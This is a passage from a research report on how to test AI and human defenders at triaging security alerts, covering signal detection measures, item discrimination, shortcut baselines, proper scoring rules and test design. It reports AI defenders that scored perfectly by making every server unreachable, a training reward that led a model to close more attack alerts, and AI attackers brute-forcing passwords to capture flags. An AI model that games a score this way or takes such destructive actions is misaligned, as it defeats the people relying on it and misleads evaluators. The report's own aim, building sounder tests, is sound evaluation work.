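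Many of the attackers in these tests are also clumsy. Claypoole and colleagues found that in the second CAGE challenge, about 40% of the attacker's service scans were of machines it had already scanned. When an attack on a service failed, the attacker tended to try the same attack again.

AI attackers can adapt more than scripts can, but testing against them doesn't make up for a lack of ordinary users. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to attack and defend the same networks. The attacker, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect flags, which are files that prove it has broken into a machine. Without a defender, it captured all six flags in a small network and 20 of 30 in a larger one. It captured none in either when a defender had administrator access to every machine.

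In the larger network, the defender achieved this apparently perfect defence with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. The score counted only captured flags, and there were no users whose work the outage could interrupt. In another run, a defender protecting a single web server locked itself out by setting the firewall rules in the wrong order. The server became unreachable to everyone, and the attacker captured 18 flags instead of 20. A mistake that would have taken a company's website offline therefore improved the result. A scoring rule that penalised lost availability, like the one Nyberg and colleagues used, would have counted heavily against both defences.

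The attacker was also noisy. In the larger network, it tried exploits that failed and guessed administrator passwords by brute force. The defenders were watching for failed logins and port scans, which are among the easiest signs of an intruder to spot, so the results probably overstate how well they would do against a quieter attacker. They also started with the advantage of administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network, and on some ranges they had 30 minutes to prepare. Stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6 are now available, which is another reason not to rely on the perfect scores.

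Detecting the attacker early didn't guarantee a good result either. On a more realistic company network, the small model alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did as the defender. But it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. A score based on compromised machines wouldn't show that alias2-mini detected the attacker quickly but responded badly.

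### How common these weaknesses are

McFadden and colleagues examined 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 common problems. Two reviewers assessed each paper and settled their disagreements by discussion. Every paper had at least two of the problems, in full or in part, and the average was 5.8. Twelve papers used an environment that was clearly too simple, and another 15 had this problem in part (41% in total). In 36 papers (55%), the researchers did not fully allow for conditions that change over time, most often because other actors, such as the attacker, always behaved the same way. Half the papers didn't fully show that the gains came from what the agent had learned rather than extra information or abilities built into the test.

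These figures cover security research in general, including malware and website testing. Only seven of the papers are about autonomous network defence, and the review excludes games with several defenders, such as CAGE Challenge 4. Leaving out ordinary users isn't one of the 11 problems, so the review doesn't measure how often researchers do it.

Nyberg and colleagues describe a few earlier studies that tested reinforcement-learning defenders on networks of fewer than ten real or virtual machines. On one of these networks, the attacker was the only user, and the paper doesn't mention false alerts.

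## Whether scores tell skilled defenders from unskilled ones

When the four automated policies on Nyberg and colleagues' range faced one of the attackers, their scores ranked them in exact order of how often they waited. The scores may therefore reflect how readily the policies acted more than how well they recognised an attack. To tell which of two defenders is more skilled, researchers have to separate these two effects, and they need enough alerts on which a good defender does better than a poor one.

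### Sensitivity and willingness to escalate

Signal detection theory assumes that every alert gives the defender some amount of evidence for an attack. Attack alerts give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The defender escalates every alert whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both can be calculated from a defender's results:

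d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the same as recall, and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate in the statistical sense. The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A defender who can't tell the two kinds of alert apart has a d′ of 0. A positive *c* means the defender is reluctant to escalate.

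Suppose defender A escalates 84% of attack alerts and 16% of benign ones, which gives d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and *c* = 0. Defender B escalates 50% and 2.3%, which gives d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and *c* = 1. Their sensitivity is equal, but their F1 scores are not:

| Prevalence | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A wins the test in which half the alerts are attacks, and B wins the other two. Neither is better at recognising attacks, and B could get A's results by escalating more readily.

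Real models with similar scores can also make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and Phi used it on most requests, including many that didn't need it.

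The best threshold depends on the prevalence of attacks and the cost of each kind of error, as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) explains. If correct decisions cost nothing, a defender should escalate an alert with content *x* when

P(*x* | attack) / P(*x* | benign) > (1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a needless escalation / cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a needless escalation and 1% of alerts are attacks, the ideal likelihood-ratio threshold for escalating an alert is 1. If only 0.1% are attacks, it rises to about 10. A defender whose threshold is ideal for a test can therefore escalate far too often in a working SOC, where attacks are rarer, with no loss of skill.

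Scoring rules can also push defenders towards a particular threshold for reporting problems. A test that counts only the errors a person catches rewards suspicion, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Rosso and colleagues' student experiment was close to such a test, because the students were not penalised for wrong reports.

These measures can be calculated for two results already described. On the first set of alerts in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 missed two of 50 attacks and escalated no benign alerts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every attack but escalated four of 50 benign alerts. The formula fails for rates of 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5/51, or about 1%. With this correction, d′ is 4.0 for GPT-5 and 3.7 for Claude, a difference too small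 to matter with so few alerts. Their criteria are on opposite sides of zero, at +0.3 for GPT-5 and −0.5 for Claude.

The other result is AIDA's lead on ALERT-BENCH. The figures Tsegai and colleagues published imply that Direct-Prompt, the best of the common designs, caught 134 of 225 attacks and escalated one benign alert. Its d′ is about 3.2 and its criterion 1.4. AIDA has a d′ of 4.1 and a criterion of 0.2, so it is more sensitive but also escalates much more readily. Its designers intended it to escalate more readily, and so required stronger grounds for closing an alert. If Direct-Prompt kept its sensitivity and adopted AIDA's criterion, the theory predicts that its F1 would rise from 0.744 to just under 0.89, about two-thirds of the way to AIDA's 0.958.

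That prediction is rough because it depends heavily on a single false alarm and assumes the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Many of Direct-Prompt's misses also followed searches that found nothing, and lowering the threshold can't supply missing evidence. Still, a change in willingness to escalate could explain a large part of the gap in F1.

### Which alerts separate good defenders from poor ones

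Exam designers can check whether each question helps distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, applied this check to security alerts. Cry Wolf is a web application that shows people a list of alerts and records whether they escalate each one.

All 73 alerts in the collection are for "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. Roden had worked as a security analyst at a university in North Carolina and modelled the alerts on real ones from its systems. Each alert lists the two cities, successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins, and the likelihood that the user had a VPN, a service that can make a person appear to be somewhere else.

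In one alert, an account logs in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours, both times through an ordinary home or office provider with no sign of a VPN. The correct answer is to escalate. In another, the cities are Miami and London and the gap is 0.9 hours, but the Miami login comes through a mobile phone company. A phone abroad may connect through its home country first, so this is a false alarm. Participants had a guide that explained such cases and listed typical travel times between the cities.

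Participants have to weigh innocent explanations to some extent, more than they would for most alerts in ALERT-BENCH. But the guide supplies most of those explanations, and everything else participants need is on the screen. The test therefore measures how well people apply written guidance, and leaves out the search for missing facts that takes up much of an analyst's time.

Fifty-one people, mostly students, each judged 50 alerts. Half the alerts were false alarms for 25 of the participants, and the intended false-alarm rate for the other 26 was 86%. Roden and Layman calculated two numbers for each alert.

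The difficulty index is the share of participants who judged the alert correctly, so a high value means an easy alert. The discrimination index compares the participants with the highest total scores with those who had the lowest, taking 27% of the group from each end. With groups of this size, that is seven people at each end:

*D* = (correct answers among the top seven − correct answers among the bottom seven) / 7

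If all seven high scorers and four of the seven low scorers get an alert right, *D* is 3/7, or 0.43. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.40 are good and values below 0.20 are poor. A negative value means that the low scorers did better, which suggests a misleading alert or a wrong answer key.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difficulty index | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Mean discrimination index | 0.30 | 0.41 |
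| Lowest and highest discrimination | −0.29 and 0.86 | −0.29 and 1.00 |
| Alerts with good discrimination | 24 | 27 |
| Too easy | 13 | 17 |
| Too hard | 7 | 2 |

About half the alerts in each set separated high scorers from low scorers well. The average *D* values are less impressive, partly because some alerts were easy. If 24 of 25 people judge an alert correctly, at most one of the bottom seven gets it wrong, so *D* can't exceed 1/7, or 0.14.

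The number of easy alerts also depends on how "too easy" is defined. Roden and Layman called an alert too easy if it was among the easiest quarter of its set and discriminated poorly, so up to about 13 of any 50 alerts could qualify. At least 92% of the participants correctly judged the alerts that did qualify. Roden and Layman still consider these alerts useful in an experiment because they help people learn what true and false alarms look like.

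The index is also very noisy because there are only seven people at each end. One person's answer changes *D* by 0.14, enough to move an alert from 0.29 ("needs improvement") to 0.43 ("good").

The index also uses the total score as the measure of skill. If a shortcut produced most of the points, alerts that fit the shortcut would have high discrimination, and an alert that required judgement might look faulty. The index can show that an alert agrees with the rest of the test, but not that the test measures skill.

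To test whether scores tell skilled defenders from unskilled ones, researchers need a separate reason to believe that some participants are more skilled, such as years of experience. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that only two of the 51 participants had worked in security. Their average precision was 0.77, compared with 0.49 for the novices. But both were in the group with 50% false alarms, where average precision was 0.75, so the comparison shows almost nothing about experience.

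High scores may reflect effort rather than skill. Roden suspected that several students had rushed through the task for course credit, and the fastest quarter of participants caught fewer true alarms.

### The effect of more false alarms

The experiment's main purpose was to find out whether a high share of false alarms makes people worse at triage. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, give the final results. Their "sensitivity" is recall, not d′. The table shows the mean, with the median in brackets:

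| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.69 (0.86) | Not significant (p = 0.098) |
| Precision | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.33) | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Minutes taken | 13.95 (13.44) | 19.25 (18.76) | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Correct decisions | 0.75 (0.74) | 0.76 (0.76) | Not tested |

The abstract gives precision as 47% lower in the second group, but 47 is the gap between the medians in percentage points. In relative terms, median precision was 59% lower.

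Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more true alarms learned better when not to escalate. The figures don't require that explanation. From the recall and the share of correct decisions, the average false-alarm rate works out at about 0.28 in the first group and 0.23 in the second. People who saw more false alarms therefore escalated a slightly smaller share of them. If the first group had kept its recall and false-alarm rate but judged seven true and 43 false alarms, its precision would have been

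0.78 × 7 / (0.78 × 7 + 0.28 × 43) = 0.31,

which is about what the second group achieved. The change in prevalence alone can explain the fall in precision. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 1.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so there is little sign of a difference in skill.

The second group's extra time is harder to explain. Layman and Roden suggest that people spend longer checking when they trust a system less, or that the second group saw too few true alarms to learn to recognise them. But the groups also differed in other ways. The 2023 paper describes the assignment as random, whereas Roden's thesis says that all 20 students in one class were put in the first group by mistake. Most of the volunteers from outside the classes, who tended to take longer, were in the second group.

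The answer key also changed. In the thesis, the second group had two true alarms and 48 false ones, and its average recall was 0.98. The 2023 paper lists seven and 43, with a recall of 0.69. (The table in the 2020 paper has six and 44.) The average times are identical in the thesis and the 2023 paper, so the researchers probably relabelled five of the 50 alerts as true alarms. If so, the averages imply that participants had escalated those five a little over half the time, so people disagreed about them. The change lowered recall by 29 points and removed the thesis's finding that more false alarms improve recall.

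Rarer attacks might still make people less sensitive. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer, though the effect was clear only when 99% of emails were harmless. A human analyst's recall in a test where half the alerts are attacks may therefore not hold in a working SOC, even if the alerts are equally hard.

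### How easy alerts hide a difference in skill

Imagine a test in which 90% of the alerts are trivial and both defenders get all of them right. On the other 10%, defender A is correct 80% of the time and defender B 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Their expected totals are

A: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%

B: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

With 100 alerts, the whole difference comes from the ten ambiguous ones, of which A gets eight right on average and B gets five. The standard error of the gap is √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2 alerts, so a gap of three points is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. B would tie with A or beat it in about one test in nine. If all 100 alerts were ambiguous, the expected gap would be 30 points with a standard error of 6.4, and B would almost never tie with A or beat it.

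In general, if a share *q* of *N* alerts is ambiguous, the gap measured in standard errors is

0.30 × √(*qN*) / √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5).

Only *qN*, the number of ambiguous alerts, affects the result. Adding 10,000 trivial alerts would make the test look far more thorough but wouldn't help separate A from B. In practice it would make separating them somewhat harder, because defenders occasionally get easy alerts wrong too. If both were right on 98% of the trivial alerts instead of all of them, the standard error in the 100-alert test would rise from 2.0 to about 2.8 points.

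ALERT-BENCH's results show that most of a test can have no effect on a ranking. All five common designs correctly closed the same 879 of 1,022 benign alerts. They also caught the same 32 attacks and missed the same 26, so they did equally well on 937 of 1,247 alerts (75%). Their ranking depends entirely on the other 310. All five used the same language model, so a more varied set of defenders would probably have disagreed more often.

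Whether an alert is trivial depends on who takes the test. *Evaluation of the quality of multiple-choice questions* examined 257 questions from pathophysiology final exams. Among high-scoring students, the easy questions had a median discrimination index of 0.11, compared with 0.24 for the other questions. Among low-scoring students, the median was 0.28 for both groups of questions. A set of easy alerts could thus test trainees reasonably well but be of little use for comparing experienced analysts.

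An alert that nobody can judge correctly can't separate skilled defenders from unskilled ones, so making alerts as hard as possible doesn't help either. Harder questions don't always separate test-takers better. For example, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) analysed language models' answers to *MMLU*, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. It found that college mathematics and abstract algebra were relatively hard but separated the models poorly, while high-school psychology was among the subjects that separated them best.

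### Whether these measures work for AI agents

Researchers can calculate d′ and the discrimination index for AI models as well as for people. The discrimination index requires many test-takers, so it can't be used for groups as small as the five people on Nyberg and colleagues' range. Researchers can get enough test-takers more easily with AI models.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applied these methods to 66 older models on 567 MMLU questions and to 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from a harder version, MMLU-Pro. It measured discrimination by correlating success on each question with the score on all the others, so that a question's own result didn't inflate the correlation. Many MMLU-Pro questions were already very easy for the newer models. Some questions had discrimination near zero or below, even though experts had reviewed the test.

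The same study found a shortcut that a total score conceals. One set of 1,000 puzzles is supposed to test deduction with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, the groups matched the answers. Nearly all the puzzles with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" fell into another. Which puzzles a model got right therefore depended partly on which animal it tended to name. The same analysis of a triage benchmark could show whether its alerts group by rule number.

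Among defensive tests, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) provides the best item-level evidence. It tested eleven AI agents on finding and repairing hidden security flaws in 250 software projects, with four attempts at each project. The task differs from triage, but the problem of comparing defenders is the same. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. The scores were close, but Claude repaired 33 projects that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 17 that Claude never did. Twenty projects were not repaired by any agent.

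Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool from exam research that estimates an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty *b* for each task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

The model puts all agents on one ability scale and assumes that every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally well. Since every agent attempted every task four times, ranking them by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. The model therefore can't show that Claude and GPT-6 Astra are good at different things.

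Other researchers use similar models to shorten tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question gives the most information when its difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) could estimate models' scores on several safety benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions per benchmark. This suggests a short triage test could work. But the ten questions reproduce the full benchmark score, including any part that comes from shortcuts.

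Results from people don't reliably predict which alerts an AI agent will find hard. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people answered one quiz question correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that short exam answers on which human markers disagreed were not necessarily hard for language models to mark.

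Asking a model to predict the difficulty works no better. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions are for students correlated at only 0.34 with the real difficulty, and GPT-4.1's at 0.44. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results. The discrimination figures from Cry Wolf therefore apply to people like those students, and using its alerts to compare AI agents would require new figures calculated from the agents' answers.

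Separating sensitivity from the criterion may be even more useful for AI agents than for people, because developers can deliberately change an agent's criterion. Dong and colleagues retrained four models to act more readily. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by one to five points, with no significant change in sensitivity. A developer could therefore improve an agent's benchmark score without making it better at recognising attacks.

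An agent's criterion in a test is also weak evidence of its criterion elsewhere. Dong and colleagues tested 44 models on physical questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and compared 18 of them on four other tests of when to act. Models with high sensitivity on the physical questions tended to have high sensitivity on three of the four tests. A model's criterion on the physical questions had almost no relationship to its criterion on three of the four tests, and the relationship on the fourth depended on three models.

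The wording of the question can account for part of the criterion. Four of the models seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased towards answering "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, so that "No" meant acting, this bias made the models act more. If triage agents have the same bias, asking "Should this alert be escalated?" could produce lower recall than asking "Can this alert be closed?", with the same model and alerts.

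## What a test of alert judgement would need

The wording of a question, the choice of rules and the marking scheme can all change a triage score while the defender's judgement stays the same. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives guidelines for building better tests. They are based on an online meeting in November 2025, where 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments discussed simulated networks.

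Recommendations for such a test include simulated users whose harmless but unusual actions "meaningfully interfere with detection and response", checked against real logs where possible. Defenders should see everything a human operator would, but not "magic" observations, such as a field that states whether a machine is compromised. Attackers should vary their strategy. Researchers should train each defender several times with different random seeds, and examine what happened on the network as well as its score.

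Hicks and colleagues wrote for people who train agents by trial and error to act on a network, so triage is not their subject. They don't ask for a shortcut baseline, an independent check of the labels or a way to score a defender that is unsure. A test of alert judgement needs these too:

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and benign alerts come from the same rules | A lookup on the rule number earns most of the points | Run simple lookups on the finished test | Staging innocent activity for each rule |
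| The deciding evidence lies outside the alert | Defenders score well without investigating | Remove the context and see whether scores fall | Keeping staff lists and change records consistent |
| Some alerts stay undecidable | Lucky guesses look like skill | Ask experts who have all the evidence | Many similar cases, because one outcome is luck |
| Prevalence and error costs are public | The ranking depends on a hidden choice | Recalculate it with other values | Large samples of benign alerts |
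| Outsiders check the labels | Correct decisions count as errors | Label a sample without seeing the key | Analysts' time |
| Attackers can imitate routine work | Defenders only have to notice noise | Compare attackers' alerts with administrators' | Skilled attackers' time |
| The final test uses unfamiliar environments | Defenders exploit the habits of one network | Compare scores on old and new networks | Building networks and keeping them secret |
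| People and AI use the same interface | Better information passes for better judgement | Record what each defender could see | People work slowly |
| Simulated users resemble real staff | Innocent activity is too tidy | Compare the alerts that each group causes | Access to real logs |

### One rule with two causes

Take a test of 100 alerts. In the first version, all 40 attack alerts are web-server errors and all 60 benign alerts are logins. The second version keeps the attack alerts but replaces 40 of the logins with web-server errors that have innocent causes, such as the company's own scanner or a developer checking links after the website has moved. A lookup that escalates every web-server error gets these results:

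| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Benign alerts escalated | 0 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Correct decisions | 100 | 60 |

Prevalence is 40% in both versions, so the fall comes entirely from the overlap. Someone who closes every alert unread also gets 60 right in the second version, so knowing the rule no longer improves accuracy.

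Another field can easily replace the rule as a shortcut. If all 40 innocent errors came from the scanner's address, a lookup on the address would score 100 again. The designers therefore have to spread both kinds of alert over the same machines, hours and page names, then search for shortcuts again.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a search of this kind. Canale simulated the logs of a large internet company with 200 staff, 26 types of attack and many innocent look-alikes, then used a simple statistical model to try to separate attack events from benign ones with one kind of information at a time. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random attack event gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.50 for identifiers, 0.61 for the set of fields present, 0.63 for timing and 0.72 for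 field contents.

These figures are reassuring, but they are averages over all the attack types, and Canale says several types are still easy to recognise by content. The search also covered every event, whereas a triage test contains only events that set off a rule. Designers of a triage test should run the search on the alerts, one attack type at a time.

### Skill above the best shortcut

Some shortcut will survive in any test. The score can allow for it:

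skill above shortcut = (score − shortcut score) / (maximum − shortcut score).

This report suggests a score on which a defender who does no better than the shortcut gets 0 and one who reaches the maximum gets 1. Weather forecasters rate forecasts against a naive forecast in the same way, but the score is not an established measure for triage.

The 35 CICIDS2017 alerts in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* show that accuracy and skill can differ widely. Closing every alert gets 30 right. GPT-5 got 34 right, which is four more than that out of a possible five, for a skill of 4/5 = 0.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 31 right, an accuracy of 89% but a skill of only 0.2. GPT-4o-mini got 18 right, for a skill of −2.4. These values are very rough because there are so few alerts.

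If a shortcut gets full marks, as in the first version of the 100-alert test, the formula divides by zero and no defender can show any skill. ALERT-BENCH comes close to this, because the rule lookup's F1 of 0.989 leaves only 0.011 to gain. AIDA's F1 of 0.958 gives a score of about −2.7, which is not evidence of bad judgement, since the lookup was chosen with the answers known. Researchers should publish the shortcut's score next to the result so that readers can see how little room the benchmark leaves.

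They should also pick the shortcut on one half of the alerts and score it on the other half, because with enough fields to try, some lookup will fit the first half by luck. The candidate shortcuts should include doing nothing, which beat every automated defender against one of the attackers on Nyberg and colleagues' range. The formula can also be unfair. If a rule is just as reliable in working SOCs, trusting it is good judgement, but defenders get no credit for that under the formula.

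### Evidence outside the alert

The 80 web-server errors in the redesigned test need something that settles most of them. Suppose the defender can search the company's change records, with this result:

| What the records show | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned work on this server at this time | 0 | 28 |
| Planned work, but on another server or at another time | 28 | 0 |
| No planned work, and other evidence fits both explanations | 12 | 12 |

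Checking only whether a record exists doesn't help, because 28 alerts of each kind have a record and 12 don't. The defender has to compare the record with the alert. A defender who does this perfectly gets the 56 alerts with records right, along with the 20 logins and, on average, half of the remaining 24. The maximum is therefore 88 out of 100. A defender with 81 correct decisions has a skill of (81 − 60)/(88 − 60) = 0.75.

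But a hundred alerts are too few for a precise result. The 95% interval for that 0.75 would run from about 0.5 to 1. With 1,000 alerts in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.67 to 0.83.

Account roles can decide a case in the same way. In Canale's simulated company, engineers can give themselves emergency access to the production systems, which is normal during an incident and suspicious otherwise. When Canale removed the tables of roles, on-call rotas and devices, a small Gemini model's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21, with the same number of false alarms. The designers of any test can run this experiment, and if scores don't fall without the context, the defenders must be getting their answers from somewhere else.

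Canale's tables are complete and correct, unlike real ones, where some records arrive late and others say only "maintenance". If every innocent change has a record and no attack does, checking for a record becomes a new shortcut for spotting attacks. A test's records need gaps and mistakes for both attacks and innocent changes, at a rate the designers know.

People and AI agents should get the same records, the same searches and the same text of each alert. The comparison on Nyberg and colleagues' range did not meet this condition. People and agents don't need to work at the same speed, but at ten minutes an alert, one person would need almost 17 hours for 100 alerts. The designers would therefore have to divide the alerts among several people and give some alerts to more than one person.

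### Alerts that nobody can settle

The last 24 web-server errors have no right answer that a defender could work out. Removing them would make the test tidier but less like the job, while requiring a verdict on them rewards luck. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that the best-known language-model benchmarks give no points for declining to answer, so guessing never scores worse than declining. Ravikumar proposes counting correct, wrong and withheld answers separately and publishing the share withheld.

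*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) already reports both the share of alerts that a system passes to human analysts and the share of its own decisions that are wrong. Readers need both figures because an agent that passes 95 of 100 alerts to analysts and gets the other five right makes no errors but saves them hardly any work.

A probability carries more information than "don't know". To reward honest probabilities, a test needs a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains that forecasters get the best expected score under such a rule by reporting what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

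The Brier score is the simplest example. The defender states a probability *q* that the alert comes from an attack, and the penalty is (*q* − 1)² if it does and *q*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The defender can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both raise the expected penalty. For an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack, the expected penalty is 0.21 for answering 0.3, 0.25 for answering 0.5, and 0.30 for answering 0. On each of the 24 undecidable alerts, an honest 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25, while a confident guess receives 0.5 on average.

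The Brier score also rewards a defender for being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that is always 70% confident with one that is 95% confident when right and 30% confident when wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.03.

Current models may not do well at this. Canale reports Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18 for two Gemini models' confidence in their triage verdicts. A model that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would get 0.25. Smaller models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because all their training examples had that value.

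The Brier score treats a missed attack and a false alarm alike, so the decision itself needs a separate score with stated costs. Canale's training reward is a warning about how easily these go wrong. The model could close an alert, call it malicious or send it for review. Leaving out the points for citing evidence, the expected rewards for an alert with attack probability *p* were

closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

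sending for review: 0.5*p*

calling it malicious: *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5.

Closing an alert earned the highest expected reward whenever the probability of an attack was below 40%, and review did so only between 40% and 50%. If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a needless escalation, a defender should close an alert only when the probability of an attack is below 1%. Before training with this reward, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types. After training, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six separate runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly.

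Analysts can also phone someone to ask about an alert, and a test can allow this for a penalty. Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being an attack, with the same 99-to-1 penalties for missing an attack and escalating a false alarm. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 for closing the alert and 0.95 for escalating it. Asking a question that always settles the matter, for a penalty of 0.2, is much better than either. If asking carried no penalty, defenders would ask about every alert. Some questions should also go unanswered, and the simulated colleagues should know only what real ones would, which takes a lot of work to script.

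### Prevalence, costs and labels

A defender can't give a sound probability that an alert is an attack without some idea of how common attacks are, so the test should tell it their prevalence as well as the penalty for each kind of error. *SIR-Bench* at least has an explicit formula, which gives detection nine times the weight of dismissal. A company with other priorities needs the separate detection and dismissal rates to calculate its own score.

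A test with realistic prevalence takes a lot of computation to run. If 0.1% of alerts come from attacks, a test with 100 attack alerts needs 100,000 alerts in total. Of the agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the one that used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) needed about 5,000 per alert, so one run would use about 500 million tokens. A smaller test with a higher, published prevalence is more practical, as long as it has enough benign alerts to measure the false-positive rate.

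Low prevalence also makes labelling errors more harmful. Attack alerts missing from the answer key lower a good defender's measured precision, as do real attacks that nobody injected. If the key listed 1% of alerts as attacks and missed as many again, a perfect defender would appear to have a precision of 50%. Errors on this scale are plausible, since Ravikumar cites an audit that estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

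In a simulation, the attacker's log records what caused most alerts, but it may omit side effects such as a server that crashes an hour later. Two analysts who didn't build the test should therefore label a random sample of alerts without seeing the answer key. They should also judge whether the available evidence could have revealed each cause, because that decides which alerts count as undecidable. At 15 minutes an alert, labelling 1,000 alerts would take each analyst 250 hours, or 500 hours in total.

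### Attackers that blend in and networks that change

The attacker's activity should also resemble normal administration. The attacker should be able to use the company's own administration tools, work during office hours and log in from machines normally used for administration. Hicks and colleagues recommend attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt to the defender. The designers can check for overlap by comparing the rules, hours and machines in the attacker's alerts with those in the administrators' alerts. If an attacker imitates an administrator perfectly, defenders cannot tell their alerts apart, so those alerts belong in the undecidable group.

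Developers who know a test well can fit their defenders to it without meaning to. Canale wrote 16 types of attack, tuned a set of detection rules and then wrote ten more types. The rules' recall fell from 0.85 on the first group to 0.22 on the second. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, since three of the new types were bulk copying of data that none of the methods could find without raising too many false alarms. Real logs were even harder for Canale's methods, which raised only one correct alert in authentication records from Los Alamos National Laboratory within a limit of ten false alarms a day.

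A test can also change the environment and keep the attack the same. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) wrote a small ransomware scenario and recorded it in three log formats. The scenario has 11 events: five attack steps, three unrelated events, and three innocent events that set off the same rules as the attack. The Elastic and Splunk formats keep the facts about an event together, while osquery puts a program and its network connection in separate rows that share an identifying number.

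A simple detection program found all five attack steps in every format, but in osquery it linked only three of them to the right program, so a response might have hit the wrong target. When the researchers added the ability to join the rows, it linked all five. Claude Opus 4.8 found every step in the first two formats but only one in osquery, so a test in Splunk's format alone would have given it full marks. The Claude result comes from a single run on a tiny scenario and reflects log reading more than judgement.

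Barbieri and colleagues changed only the format. A fuller test would also change the company's staff, software and working habits, and withhold at least one network from developers until the final round. Once the results are public, that network is no longer new to developers, so the designers need a supply of others.

### Testing the simulated users

In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure how human a simulated user looks. They trained a neural network on connection logs from a university campus, dividing each machine's day into one-minute intervals. The network learned to distinguish desktops and laptops that people use from printers, servers, thermostats and other devices that mostly run by themselves. Its accuracy ranged from 93.9% to 97.0% over three academic terms.

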